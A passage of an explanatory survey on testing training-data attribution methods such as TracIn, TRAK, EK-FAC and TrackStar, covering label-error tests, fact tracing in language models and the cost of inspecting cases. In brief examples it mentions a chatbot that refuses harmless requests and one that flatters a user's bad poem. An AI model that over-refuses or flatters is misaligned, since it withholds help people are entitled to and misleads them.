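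The subclass test is harder, because two examples with the same merged label can still belong to different subclasses. Residuals alone did about as well as chance. But comparing raw pixels succeeded for 95% of the convolutional network's MNIST queries, against 97% for the cosine of gradients. On CIFAR-10 the rates were 31% and 43%. When Hanawa and colleagues required all of the top ten examples to share the query's subclass, the cosine of gradients succeeded for only 1% of the CIFAR-10 queries. This may be partly because the model could predict the merged labels without separating cats from trucks. The researchers plotted the models' activations to check this, and the clusters for CIFAR-10 were vague.

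### Scores from models with random weights

In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked whether someone without the resources to train a model could still compute useful influence scores for it. They computed scores using random weights for logistic regression and a three-layer network on MNIST, and for a ResNet-9 on a cats-versus-dogs task. They measured the linear datamodeling score (LDS) using 50 models, each trained on a random half of the 5,000 training examples.

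TRAK, influence functions and TracIn all scored above zero, and TRAK scored highest. Representer points, a method that expresses the output of a network's last layer as a sum of contributions from the training examples, scored close to chance.

In logistic regression, influence scores can carry signal even when the model has learned nothing. With ten classes, such a model gives each class a probability of 0.1, so each example's residual is −0.9 for the labelled class and 0.1 for the other nine. The dot product of two residuals is 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90 if the labels match, and −0.09 − 0.09 + 8 × 0.01 = −0.10 if they differ. The score is therefore the overlap between the two images, multiplied by 0.9 for the same label and by −0.1 for different labels. This is a reasonable guess about which examples will help, but anyone could compute it from the images and labels without a model.

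In a network with hidden layers, the architecture also affects which inputs count as similar. Zhang and colleagues found indirect evidence of this when they used TRAK scores from other models to predict the behaviour of a ResNet-9. Scores from a second ResNet-9 had an LDS of 0.32. A residual network with 1.5% as many weights still reached 0.21, but logistic regression reached only 0.05. A ResNet-18 scored 0.10, while a deeper version of the ResNet-9 with about as many weights scored 0.28. Training the other models to imitate the first ResNet-9's outputs made little difference.

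These results can be consistent with the randomisation test, in which the trained and random models' rankings had almost nothing in common, because two rankings can both be informative and still look unrelated. Suppose the trained model's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects, the random model's scores have a correlation of 0.2, and their errors are independent. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which Hanawa and colleagues would count as no different from zero. TRAK's results also improved as Zhang and colleagues averaged over more random networks. Averaging should help if the networks share a weak signal and have independent noise.

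The query's label may also explain part of the low correlation. Hanawa and colleagues defined a query by its image and the model's predicted class. A random model usually predicts the wrong class, so if they used each model's own prediction, the two rankings were usually for different labels.

A score from an untrained network can legitimately be useful, because training starts from random weights and the gradients there can indicate what the network will learn from the data. But this means a positive LDS is not evidence that a score reflects what a particular model learned. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that the LDS compares scores with newly trained models, so it does not test an explanation of one fixed model. As with probes, running the method on untrained networks gives a better baseline than random guessing.

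The same caution applies to their removal experiment. They trained a small network on 500 images, removed the top-ranked examples for a test image, retrained, and checked whether the prediction became wrong. Removing examples ranked by untrained networks changed predictions from right to wrong more often than removing random examples. Removing the most similar images with the same label might have done so too, and would have been a stronger comparison than random removal.

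### GPT-2 before fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues also computed scores with GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Unlike a model with random weights, the original GPT-2 had already learned a great deal about language from other text. TRAK had an LDS of 0.182 with the original GPT-2 and 0.161 with the fine-tuned model. The original model's advantage is small, and another measurement in the same paper gives 0.169 for the fine-tuned model.

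The researchers kept the 60% of training examples with the highest scores and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them. Evaluation loss was lower than with a random 60%, and about the same whether the scores came from the original or the fine-tuned model. For this dataset, fine-tuning seems to add little that TRAK can use. The experiment did not test how much of the signal came from pretraining, because it did not include a GPT-2 with random weights.

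### Finding wrong labels with self-influence

The most common practical test of influence scores is whether they can find wrong labels. The tester changes some of the training labels, trains a model, and ranks the training examples by self-influence, which is each example's score on itself. A good method should put the mislabelled examples at the top of the list, where a person checking labels would start.

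Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) used this test when they introduced TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. They changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, each to the wrong class to which a model trained on correct labels gave the highest probability. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points; a random order would give 20%. Correcting the labels that TracIn found also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other two methods.

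The label-error test works because an example with a wrong label usually disagrees with the rest of the data. The model gives the label a low probability, so the example has a large gradient, and training on it greatly reduces its loss. In logistic regression, the dot product of an example's gradient with itself is |r|²|x|², where x is the input and r is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. With two classes, |r|² = 2(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives the example's label.

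The training loss, −log p, also depends only on p, so if all the inputs have the same length, this self-influence and the training loss rank them in the same order. If the lengths differ, the loss can be better at finding wrong labels. Suppose a wrongly labelled image has p = 0.1 and |x|² = 1, while a bright, correctly labelled one has p = 0.6 and |x|² = 9. The wrongly labelled image ranks first by loss (2.30 against 0.51) but second by self-influence (1.62 against 2.88).

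This applies closely to the CIFAR-10 experiment, because Pruthi and colleagues computed TracIn scores only for the last layer. The same formula holds there for each checkpoint, with the layer's incoming activations in place of x. TracIn's self-influence is thus the sum over checkpoints of squared prediction errors, weighted by the size of the activations. Adding up checkpoints probably helped because the network eventually fitted 99.6% of its training labels, including most of the wrong ones, which by then stood out less. The influence function used only the final model.

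The natural baseline for self-influence is therefore the average training loss over the same checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues compared TracIn with two other attribution methods and noted that wrong labels can be found without using influence. Unless self-influence identifies wrong labels better than the loss does, success on this test shows only that the model had trouble fitting the examples.

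Zhang and colleagues also ran the label test on untrained networks, with 100 flipped labels among 1,000 examples. TRAK, influence functions and TracIn all had an AUC above 0.5, so each ranked a randomly chosen mislabelled example above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one more than half the time. TRAK can do this without training because it compares each example's gradient with those of the other training examples. An image of a 7 labelled 1 can have an unusual gradient among the images labelled 1 even when the weights are random.

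The result for TracIn is harder to explain. A random network does not systematically assign higher probability to right labels than to wrong ones, so an image's gradient should on average be equally long with either. The same reasoning applies to influence functions in logistic regression, because the Hessian there does not depend on the labels. With 100 wrong labels, chance typically moves the AUC up or down by about 0.03, which could explain a value slightly above 0.5.

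### Why finding wrong labels does not validate an explanation

The label-error test uses only the scores for each training example's influence on itself. Explaining a query requires scores for the influence of one example on another, and these could all be wrong without changing the test's result.

The label test depends on the same long gradients that spoil the class tests. A method that ignored the query and returned the length of each training example's gradient would find wrong labels exactly as well as the self-influence of the gradient dot product, but it would give every query the same explanation. The cosine of gradients did best on the class tests, but it can't rank examples by self-influence because its score for any example with itself is 1.

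The outcome can also depend on the training run. Nguyen and colleagues trained 50 models on small versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels and found that the share of these errors detected varied widely between models.

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) introduces a method for predicting the effect of leaving an example out of a particular training run. It uses label-error detection mainly to check the method where measuring that effect would take too much computation, and states that the method was not designed for finding errors.

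When measuring the effect of leaving out an example takes little compute, researchers can report both how well a method's scores agree with that effect and how well they find wrong labels. *TICDA* (2026) reports both for models that make predictions about tables from examples in their input, which need no retraining when an example is left out. On one such model, TabDPT, its method scored 0.79 for agreement with leave-one-out effects and had an AUC of 0.88 for finding wrong labels. Another method, DemoShapley, had the same AUC but agreed better with the leave-one-out effects, so the label test could not distinguish the two methods.

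### How quanda groups the tests

*quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) is an open-source toolkit that runs many of these tests on different attribution methods. It sorts the tests into three groups.

| Group | What the tests compare scores with | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The results of retraining | LDS |
| Downstream tasks | A practical goal | Class detection, subclass detection, wrong labels, shortcuts |
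| Heuristics | A property that good scores should have | Parameter randomisation, top-k cardinality, mixed datasets |

Top-k cardinality measures whether a method keeps returning the same examples. With 100 queries and the top ten examples for each, a method could return up to 1,000 different examples. If it returns only 50, the score is 0.05. This detects the problem with long gradients without assuming that the top example should share the query's class.

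The grouping also changes what the class test means. Hanawa and colleagues use it to test whether people would find an explanation convincing, while quanda treats it as the task of inferring a query's label from its top-ranked examples. Neither use shows that those examples caused the prediction.

The shortcut test comes closer to checking the explanation of a particular query. In a demonstration on Tiny ImageNet, Bareeva and colleagues added a yellow box to 20% of the training images of pomegranates. If the network then relies on the box to recognise a pomegranate, a good method should rank the training images with boxes highly. The toolkit can leave out test images for which the network probably did not use the box. But finding images with yellow boxes requires no model, so a simple visual-similarity baseline would be useful here too.

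For the mixed-dataset test, they added 200 sketches of pandas labelled "basketball" and checked whether the scores attributed the network's predictions for similar sketches to the added ones. For the label test, they trained a second network on data with 30% of the labels wrong. They compared representer points, influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and random scores.

The results are a weak basis for ranking the methods, and the paper presents them in a chart without giving scores in the text. TRAK normally averages over several models, but quanda explains one fixed model, so here TRAK had to use just one. The influence function and TracIn used only the last layer to save time. Bareeva and colleagues say both restrictions made the attributions worse.

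Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, had already run four of these tests side by side on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report that earlier methods performed inconsistently across the tests, took a lot of computation, or both. Their label-error test ranks training examples by the total size of their scores over all the test queries, instead of by self-influence as is usual. It therefore uses the scores between different examples, but the totals still don't show whether the ranking for any one query is right.

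The tests that need less compute have not removed the need for retraining. quanda's *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?*, part of the toolkit's documentation, says that the linear datamodeling score (LDS) eases the computational burden of measuring the effects of retraining but does not fully solve the problem. According to quanda's *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)*, this benchmark is the most computationally demanding in the toolkit. For each of four datasets, quanda provides 100 models already trained on random subsets, so that users do not have to do the retraining themselves.

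## What influence scores retrieve in language models

The training texts that an influence method ranks highest for a language model's output often share words with it. Some of these texts may have contributed to the output, but others only share its words. For example, if a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a text stating that fact contains both "France" and "Paris", but a hotel advertisement can too. The usual baseline is BM25, a search formula that scores a text by how many of the query's words it contains, giving more weight to rare words. BM25 doesn't use the model, so a ranking that BM25 could have produced is not evidence of what the model learned.

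### Tracing facts to their sources

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on Wikipedia sentences with a name blanked out. Each query asked for a fact that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and the correct texts were the training sentences that stated that fact. They measured the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1/r over the queries, where r is the rank of the first correct text. For two queries with ranks of 1 and 4, the MRR is (1 + 0.25)/2, or about 0.63.

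BM25 had an MRR of 0.78. TracIn, which compares gradients, reached 0.62 at best, and comparing the model's hidden activations reached 0.64. The comparison favoured the model-based methods, because they only had to rank a few hundred candidates that included all the correct ones, while BM25's score is for the full set.

TracIn scored 0.62 with checkpoints saved during pretraining, but only 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning. Its gradients were therefore better at finding a fact's sources when the model still got the fact wrong than after the model had learned it. As in a failed randomisation test, much of the ranking must come from something other than the learned fact, probably the wording. Saturation may also contribute, because the gradient shrinks once a model predicts an answer confidently.

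Akyürek and colleagues then invented facts about entities with names such as "entity-4", which could also appear as "IV-entity". They also paraphrased the relations between entities. TracIn's MRR was now 1.00 and BM25's was 0.88. Among the top ten texts, 99.5% of TracIn's were correct, compared with 52% of BM25's. The invented facts shared fewer words with their sources, but they were also certain to be new to the model, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences explains TracIn's better results.

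Both kinds of method can fail because of wording. *FASTTRACK* (2024), which proposes another way to trace facts, reports that BM25 retrieved texts that contradicted the query and did much worse when the wording was paraphrased. It also reports that TracIn missed texts that supported the fact but posed the question differently.

BM25 does not always outperform gradient methods on more natural text either. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) traced counterfactual statements in Pythia-1B, with 66 queries and 5,473 candidates. Gradient similarity had an MRR of 0.84, against 0.58 for BM25. Counterfactual statements, like the invented entities, are presumably new to the model, so gradient methods should do best in this setting.

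### More abstract matches in larger models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), from Anthropic, used the EK-FAC approximation to scale influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. According to a summary by appliedAI, the most influential training texts for the smaller models mainly shared words with the query, while those for the larger models were related to it in meaning. Training texts in a different language from the query had almost no influence in small models, but their influence grew with model size.

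Scoring every training text would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used two shortcuts. One was to preselect candidates by TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap similar to BM25. Candidates chosen this way already share words with the query, so an influential text with different wording may never be scored. The preselection is less likely to explain why the matches became more abstract as the models grew.

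### Texts that state a fact and texts that change the answer

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, ranked all 365 million passages of C4, a collection of web text, for a model with eight billion parameters that they had trained on it. Their method, TrackStar, processes the gradient of each text and each query in five steps:

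1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
2. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the training algorithm has already estimated.
3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection.
4. Shrink the directions that many texts or many queries share, such as those that reflect the template "is located in the following country".
5. Divide by the length of the result.

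The score is the dot product of the two processed gradients. Chang and colleagues checked whether each top-ranked text stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on the text and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The table gives the results for 5,415 facts, with either 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences or all of C4 as candidates. Gecko is a separate model that represents texts as vectors so that a program can compare their meaning.

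| Texts chosen by | MRR for stating the fact, Wikipedia | Rise in probability, Wikipedia | MRR for stating the fact, C4 | Rise in probability, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation (they state the fact) | – | +0.52% | – | – |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact, but training on the texts TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the answer more. On Wikipedia, those texts also raised it more than sentences known to state the fact.

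The one-step test favours gradient methods because a small training step on a text changes the query's loss by roughly the dot product of the text's and query's gradients, which is close to what these methods compute. The test also measures which texts could still change the answer rather than which ones originally taught it. If a fact appeared many times in training, one more statement of it may change the model little. In Nguyen and colleagues' image classifiers, scores that tracked the effect of an extra training step on an example did not track the effect of removing that example.

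For facts of moderate frequency, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten texts stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the names. Some texts that did not state the fact could still support a guess. For the native language of a Dutch poet, the top text said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top text was about a different man named Alemayehu, so the model may have predicted Addis Ababa from the first name. Other texts seem to be noise. The top text for the city where Cadillac was founded described a podcast about games and comics.

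Texts that stated the fact ranked higher as the models grew and as training went on, although even the largest model's top-ranked texts often did not state it. The rise in ranking fits the Anthropic study's trend towards matches in meaning.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* whether language models solve simple mathematics problems by recalling answers from their pretraining data. They used EK-FAC to rank five million pretraining documents by influence for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used 40 factual queries and 40 reasoning queries for each model. The reasoning queries included calculating (7 − 4) × 7 and finding the slope of a line.

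Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the top 500 documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual queries and 30% of the larger model's. For the reasoning queries, they found it only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. They did find solutions to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries in a random subset of the documents, so the answers were not simply missing from the data. The documents with these solutions did not rank near the top.

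Many of the top documents showed how to solve the type of problem in the query. For slopes, the top 100 included code or a formula for the calculation in 16 of 20 queries for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. A document's influence on one slope query also correlated with its influence on others that used different numbers. Similar wording could explain this correlation, so the researchers repeated the measurement with control queries that looked similar but required no reasoning. Most of the correlation disappeared. They attribute most of the remaining correlation in the reasoning queries to the procedure and some to the formatting of the steps.

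These results are good evidence that the scores reflect more than shared numbers and phrasing. They are weaker evidence that the models learned to reason from these documents, because the researchers could not retrain either model without them. The researchers did check the method on a 7B model's fine-tuning data, where removing the highest-scoring documents lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. They also note that their sample of five million documents could have missed rare ones that the models relied on for reasoning, though they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

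### When the expected examples do not come out on top

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that they mostly do not. They fine-tuned two 7B chat models, from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, on small datasets and decided in advance which examples should be influential. They tested two influence functions, DataInf and LiSSA, and aplain comparison of gradients against a method based on the similarity of hidden activations.

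In one test, the fine-tuning data contained 20 harmful examples, and the query was a harmful response. With 20 harmless examples mixed in, the gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first for 93–95% of the Llama queries. With 230 harmless examples, they did so for at most 7%, which is no better than chance. Activation similarity stayed at 98%. In another test, the model had to carry out one of ten grammatical transformations. The gradient-based methods ranked an example of the same transformation first for 14–39% of the Llama queries, and activation similarity did so for all of them.

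Li and colleagues name three causes:

- **The inverse Hessian is too hard to approximate.** With damping λ, they argue, the inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by λ, so the influence function reduces to a comparison of gradients.
- **It is unclear when fine-tuning has converged.** The methods' accuracy was low and unstable from one checkpoint to the next.
- **Changes in the weights do not track changes in behaviour.** Harmless and harmful data both moved Llama's weights by a distance of 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests, about 91% of the time.

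The last argument leaves out direction, which the influence formula includes. Two movements of equal length can have opposite effects. The argument about the Hessian holds only in directions with little curvature. If λ is 0.1 and the curvature in some direction is 0.9, the inverse there is 1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 1, not 1/0.1 = 10. Even if most directions have low curvature, the argument fails when the training gradients lie mainly in the high-curvature directions.

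A simpler cause may be long gradients, which also distorted the rankings for images. The formula in the paper does not correct for them. When Chang and colleagues divided by gradient length on the Wikipedia sentences, the MRR of a plain gradient comparison rose from 0.06 to 0.27. Kachler and colleagues had each method search about 10,000 chat examples for 66 toxic ones. LESS, which uses the cosine of gradients, had an average precision of 0.66, compared with 0.40 for activation similarity, 0.29 for BM25 and 0.15 for DataInf. A random order would give about 0.01. Li and colleagues used a different model and different data, but their conclusion does not extend to every gradient method.

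Like the class tests for images, most of the tests also assume that an influential example must resemble the query. In one experiment, Li and colleagues went further and fine-tuned new models on only the examples each method selected. For emotions and grammar, the examples chosen by activation similarity gave better models. This shows which examples make good training data when used alone, not which ones were responsible for the original model's outputs.

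### Removing the texts that carry a property

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, first established that a model's answer depended on certain texts and then checked whether influence scores could find them. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and remove every training sentence that contains it.
2. Train one model on all the data and another on the filtered data. Keep only the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
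3. For each of these items, rank the training sentences and count how many of the top ten are among the removed ones.

Each test item pairs a correct sentence with one or more incorrect ones, such as "The boy hurt himself" with "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on an incorrect one. The subtraction should cancel the influence of what the two versions share, including most of their words.

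They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or word fragments) from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and another model on Wikipedia. Each ranking covered a sample of about five million sentences. They compared plain gradient similarity, a simplified version of TrackStar, and K-FAC, which is closely related to EK-FAC. The table shows results for the largest models. "Lost" counts items that only the model trained on all the data got right, and "gained" counts items that only the model trained on filtered data got right.

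| Property | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Lost | Gained | Best precision in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98% | 91% | 69 | 1 | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86% | 54% | 33 | 1 | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 59% | 45% | 191 | 49 | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75% | 50% | 354 | 103 | 30% |
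| Facts, Common Corpus | 19% | 15% | 52 | 30 | 35% at most |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 21% | 17% | 261 | 158 | 26% at most |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. The choice of method matters a great deal for some patterns, such as the "which" questions, where TrackStar's precision was only 15%.

BM25's results depend on which words remain after the subtraction. For "himself" and "herself", everything else in the sentence cancels, so BM25 retrieves sentences containing "himself". The researchers had removed sentences by searching for such words, so BM25's precision was 100%. It matched the best influence method on the "which" questions and did worse everywhere else. For a fact such as "Paris is in France", with "Paris is in Germany" as the incorrect version, only "France" remains, so BM25 cannot rank sentences that also mention Paris higher. It improved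 substantially when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone, so its poor result on facts is partly due to the experiment's design.

Most of the retrieved sentences that had the property also shared the query's decisive word or pattern, such as "himself". In the largest model, 79–99% did. This isn't necessarily a fault, because sentences containing "himself" are probably the best place to learn how to use it. But high precision therefore doesn't show that the scores detect a grammatical pattern apart from its words. The scores aren't simply a word search either, since that would have found every reflexive pronoun.

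Many of the other retrieved sentences contained part of the pattern. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could support "The boy hurt himself" because it also links a pronoun to the subject. For facts, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned just one. Sentences with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% and overlapped with these groups. The researchers attribute their retrieval to the division by gradient length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. A few sentences expressed the right relation for a different subject, such as the capital of another country.

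The evidence on facts is weaker than the evidence on grammar. Filtering lowered accuracy on facts by only three or four points, and for every 52 facts lost from Common Corpus, the filtered model gained 30. The two models saw their data in different orders, so some facts may have been lost or gained by chance and may never have depended on the removed sentences. Low precision on those facts would be weak evidence about the influence scores. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the model may also gain facts because removing sentences about Warsaw removes a wrong answer that competes with Prague. Training with several seeds would help separate the two explanations, but the study used only one.

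The filters were imperfect as well. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for "which" questions found only 62% of the real cases, and only 62% of what it flagged was correct, so some apparent errors may be correct retrievals. The models are also small, and the study used the standard score for a query, not newer methods that score texts against a concept.

### Retraining without the influential sentences

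Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores find sentences that matter. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether the retrieved sentences matter even if they lack the expected property. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in five models with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences.

For each phenomenon, they scored every training sentence by its influence on the model's preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones. They set aside the sentences that a hand-written filter identified as direct examples and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. Then they trained a new model without those 60,000, keeping the starting weights and the order of the remaining data the same, and tested it on sentence pairs they had not used to compute the scores.

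For all 15 phenomena in all five models, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also specific to the phenomenon. Removing the sentences influential for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points when the sentences removed were those influential for another.

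Shared words don't explain the effect. When Dai and colleagues used BM25 to choose 60,000 sentences from the same pool, removing them did less damage. The influential sentences scored only 15–33% higher on BM25 than the random ones, and about half as high as the sentences chosen with BM25. They resembled the phenomenon much more in structure than in wording. Where the researchers could measure this, the influential sentences met a larger share of the filter's structural conditions than the random ones, by a median factor of 4.7.

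For the five phenomena with enough direct examples to test, removing 60,000 direct examples also did less damage than removing the influential sentences. The researchers removed only a random subset of the direct examples, and the model could still learn the same pattern from the rest, so this result does not show that direct examples are less useful in general.

The largest losses need more caution because they mostly came from phenomena that the models had barely learned. On one of them, the original models were right only 31% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The test pairs also come from the same templates as the pairs used for scoring. For these phenomena, removing the sentences may have changed how the model reacts to the templates without changing much of its grammar.

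### Errors or indirect evidence

Whether a retrieved text has the expected property depends partly on how the researchers define that property. One of Dai and colleagues' queries was "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", with "itself" as the wrong ending. One of the influential sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." Dai and colleagues count it as indirect evidence because its subject contains no relative clause like "who can sell some couch". Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence with a reflexive pronoun, so they would have counted it as direct evidence.

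For grammar, the retraining results show that texts without the expected property are not all errors. But the results apply to groups of 60,000 sentences, and the measured loss would be the same if a quarter of a group caused all of it and the rest were noise, so an unexpected sentence at the top of one ranking could belong to either part. Dai and colleagues also did not check by hand how many direct examples their filters missed, so some of the "indirect" evidence may be direct.

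For facts, it is still unclear whether high-ranking sentences that contain only one of the two names really influence the answer. A text that mentions France but not Paris could do so by making "France" a more likely answer to any question about a country. Chang and colleagues' one-step test supports this idea, but it favours gradient methods. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences with both names along with many that had only one, so their retraining can't separate the two effects. A better test would remove only the high-ranking sentences with one name and compare the result with removing random sentences that mention the same name. Such tests take a lot of computation even for small models. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models for their retraining experiments, which took about 5,700 GPU hours.

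## The cost and limits of inspecting one test case at a time

Influence methods rank the training data separately for every query, and saliency methods produce a separate map for every image. But developers usually have a broader question, such as why a chatbot refuses harmless requests or whether a classifier relies on snow. To answer it by inspecting cases, they must compute scores and read the results for enough cases to come across the behaviour. Even then, their findings may not hold for the model in general.

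### Computing the scores

Computing the influence score ∇L(z′)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z) takes several steps, and only some of them recur with each new query.

| Step | How often | Reusable for later queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate the Hessian | Once per model | Yes |
| Compute the gradient of each training example | Once per example | Yes, if there is room to store it |
| Compute the query's gradient | Once per query | No |
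| Multiply by the inverse Hessian | Once per query, or once per training example | Only on the training side |
| Compare the query with every training example | Once per query | No |

The inverse Hessian can multiply either the query gradient or the training gradient without changing the score. With 100 queries and a million training examples, multiplying the query gradients takes 100 products instead of a million. How much compute each product takes depends on the approximation. An iterative solver starts again for every query, while EK-FAC can reuse its approximation.

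Training gradients are the same for every query, but they can be too large to store. For a model with eight billion parameters, one gradient takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing gradients for the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues ranked would take almost six million terabytes. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, which reduces the total to about 48 terabytes. A new query then requires computing one gradient and making one pass through the stored numbers, and many queries can share that pass.

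More exact methods can reuse less computation from one query to the next. With MAGIC, 100 queries would take as much compute as 300 to 500 training runs. Saliency maps take far less. A gradient map takes one backward pass, and SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies of the image takes 50.

### Reading and sampling

A developer who reads the top 20 texts for each of 100 queries, at a minute per text, spends about 33 hours reading. A minute may be enough to check whether a text states a fact, but it is less likely to be enough to work out how a text could have supported a guess. Top-ranked texts often share words with the query, so a careful reader would also read the top 20 from BM25 for comparison, which doubles the time to about 67 hours.

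The number of queries needed depends on how rare the behaviour is. If it occurs in 1% of cases, the chance that n random cases all miss it is 0.99ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298, so the developer needs roughly 300 cases for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The table also gives the reading time, assuming 20 texts per case and a minute per text.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Random cases for a 95% chance of meeting it | Hours of reading |
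|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |

One example is rarely enough to recognise a pattern. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of cases at least five times, a developer needs to inspect about 900 cases. This assumes they recognise the behaviour whenever it appears. If they notice it only half the time, they need about 600 cases for a 95% chance of noticing it at least once.

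Developers will find rare behaviour sooner if they inspect suspicious cases instead of random ones, such as outputs that users have complained about. However, the cases they find will not indicate how common the behaviour is.

### From one explanation to a general claim

A query contains much more than the behaviour the developer wants to explain. Suppose a chatbot praises a bad poem about the sea, and the developer uses that reply as a query to find out why the chatbot flatters people. The reply's gradient also reflects the poem, the sea and the format of the reply. If the part of the gradient that all flattering replies share has length 1, and the part specific to this reply has length 3 and is perpendicular to it, the shared part makes up only 1/(1 + 9) = 10% of the squared length. Training texts about poetry could then easily outrank texts that teach flattery.

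People also generalise too quickly from the explanations they have read. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives an example from a classifier of film reviews. In one positive review, SHAP scored "memorable" at 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1, the highest in the sentence, and "for" at −0.02. A reader might conclude that the classifier relies on strongly positive words and ignores function words.

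To check the first half of that conclusion, they wrote it as a rule that any word at least as positive as "memorable", according to the dataset's own ratings, has a score between 0.48 and 1. The rule applied to 1.6% of the words in the reviews and was right for 3.1% of those. To make it right 90% of the time, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which includes the scores of about 71% of all words. The other half of the conclusion was more accurate, holding for 64% of function words if "ignores" means a score between −0.05 and 0.05.

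The 3.1% figure is low partly because the rule is so strict. It uses the top score in one sentence as the minimum for every similar word, and only 0.2% of all words score that high. A looser rule, that strongly positive words score above 0.01, was right about 92% of the time. The example was therefore a fairly good guide to the direction of similar words' scores but a very poor guide to their size.

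They also simulated analysts who look at 1, 10 or 30 randomly chosen reviews and make general claims. Some start with a belief, for example that function words score close to zero, and adjust it to what they see. Others take the range that contains the middle 90% of the scores they have seen. The table shows how often the claims were right on 1,910 other sentences, averaged over five random draws.

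| Sentences inspected | Positive words, from a belief | Positive words, from observed range | Function words, from a belief | Function words, from observed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 45% | 58% | 73% |
| 10 | 71% | 75% | 56% | 84% |
| 30 | 66% | 82% | 57% | 86% |

More examples helped the analysts who followed the data but hardly helped those who started from a belief. The drawback was that the observed ranges also grew wider. After 30 sentences, the range for function words would have included a random word's score about three times out of four.

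A more systematic approach took about three hours. Using 300 sentences and software that tuned the ranges, the researchers wrote nine rules that covered every word and were right for 89% of the words in the other sentences. They call this only a crude understanding, because a random word's score would have fallen within the predicted range about 74% of the time. The rules also describe SHAP scores, so even accurate rules will misrepresent the classifier if the scores do.

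### How engineers use saliency maps

Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, interviewed five professionals who use saliency maps to improve image models. Their accounts suggest that people save time mainly by looking at fewer cases. One engineer wanted to check the map for every image but usually checked only those in a category where the model was inaccurate, or even fewer. Another, whose classifier had more than 4,000 classes, looked at only a few major ones. At a minute per map, checking ten maps for each of 4,000 classes would take 667 hours.

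A reviewer who checks only a classifier's mistakes can miss a shortcut. If the classifier recognises a hospital's tag instead of a disease, it will be right whenever the tag and the disease appear together, so the reviewer would never see those images.

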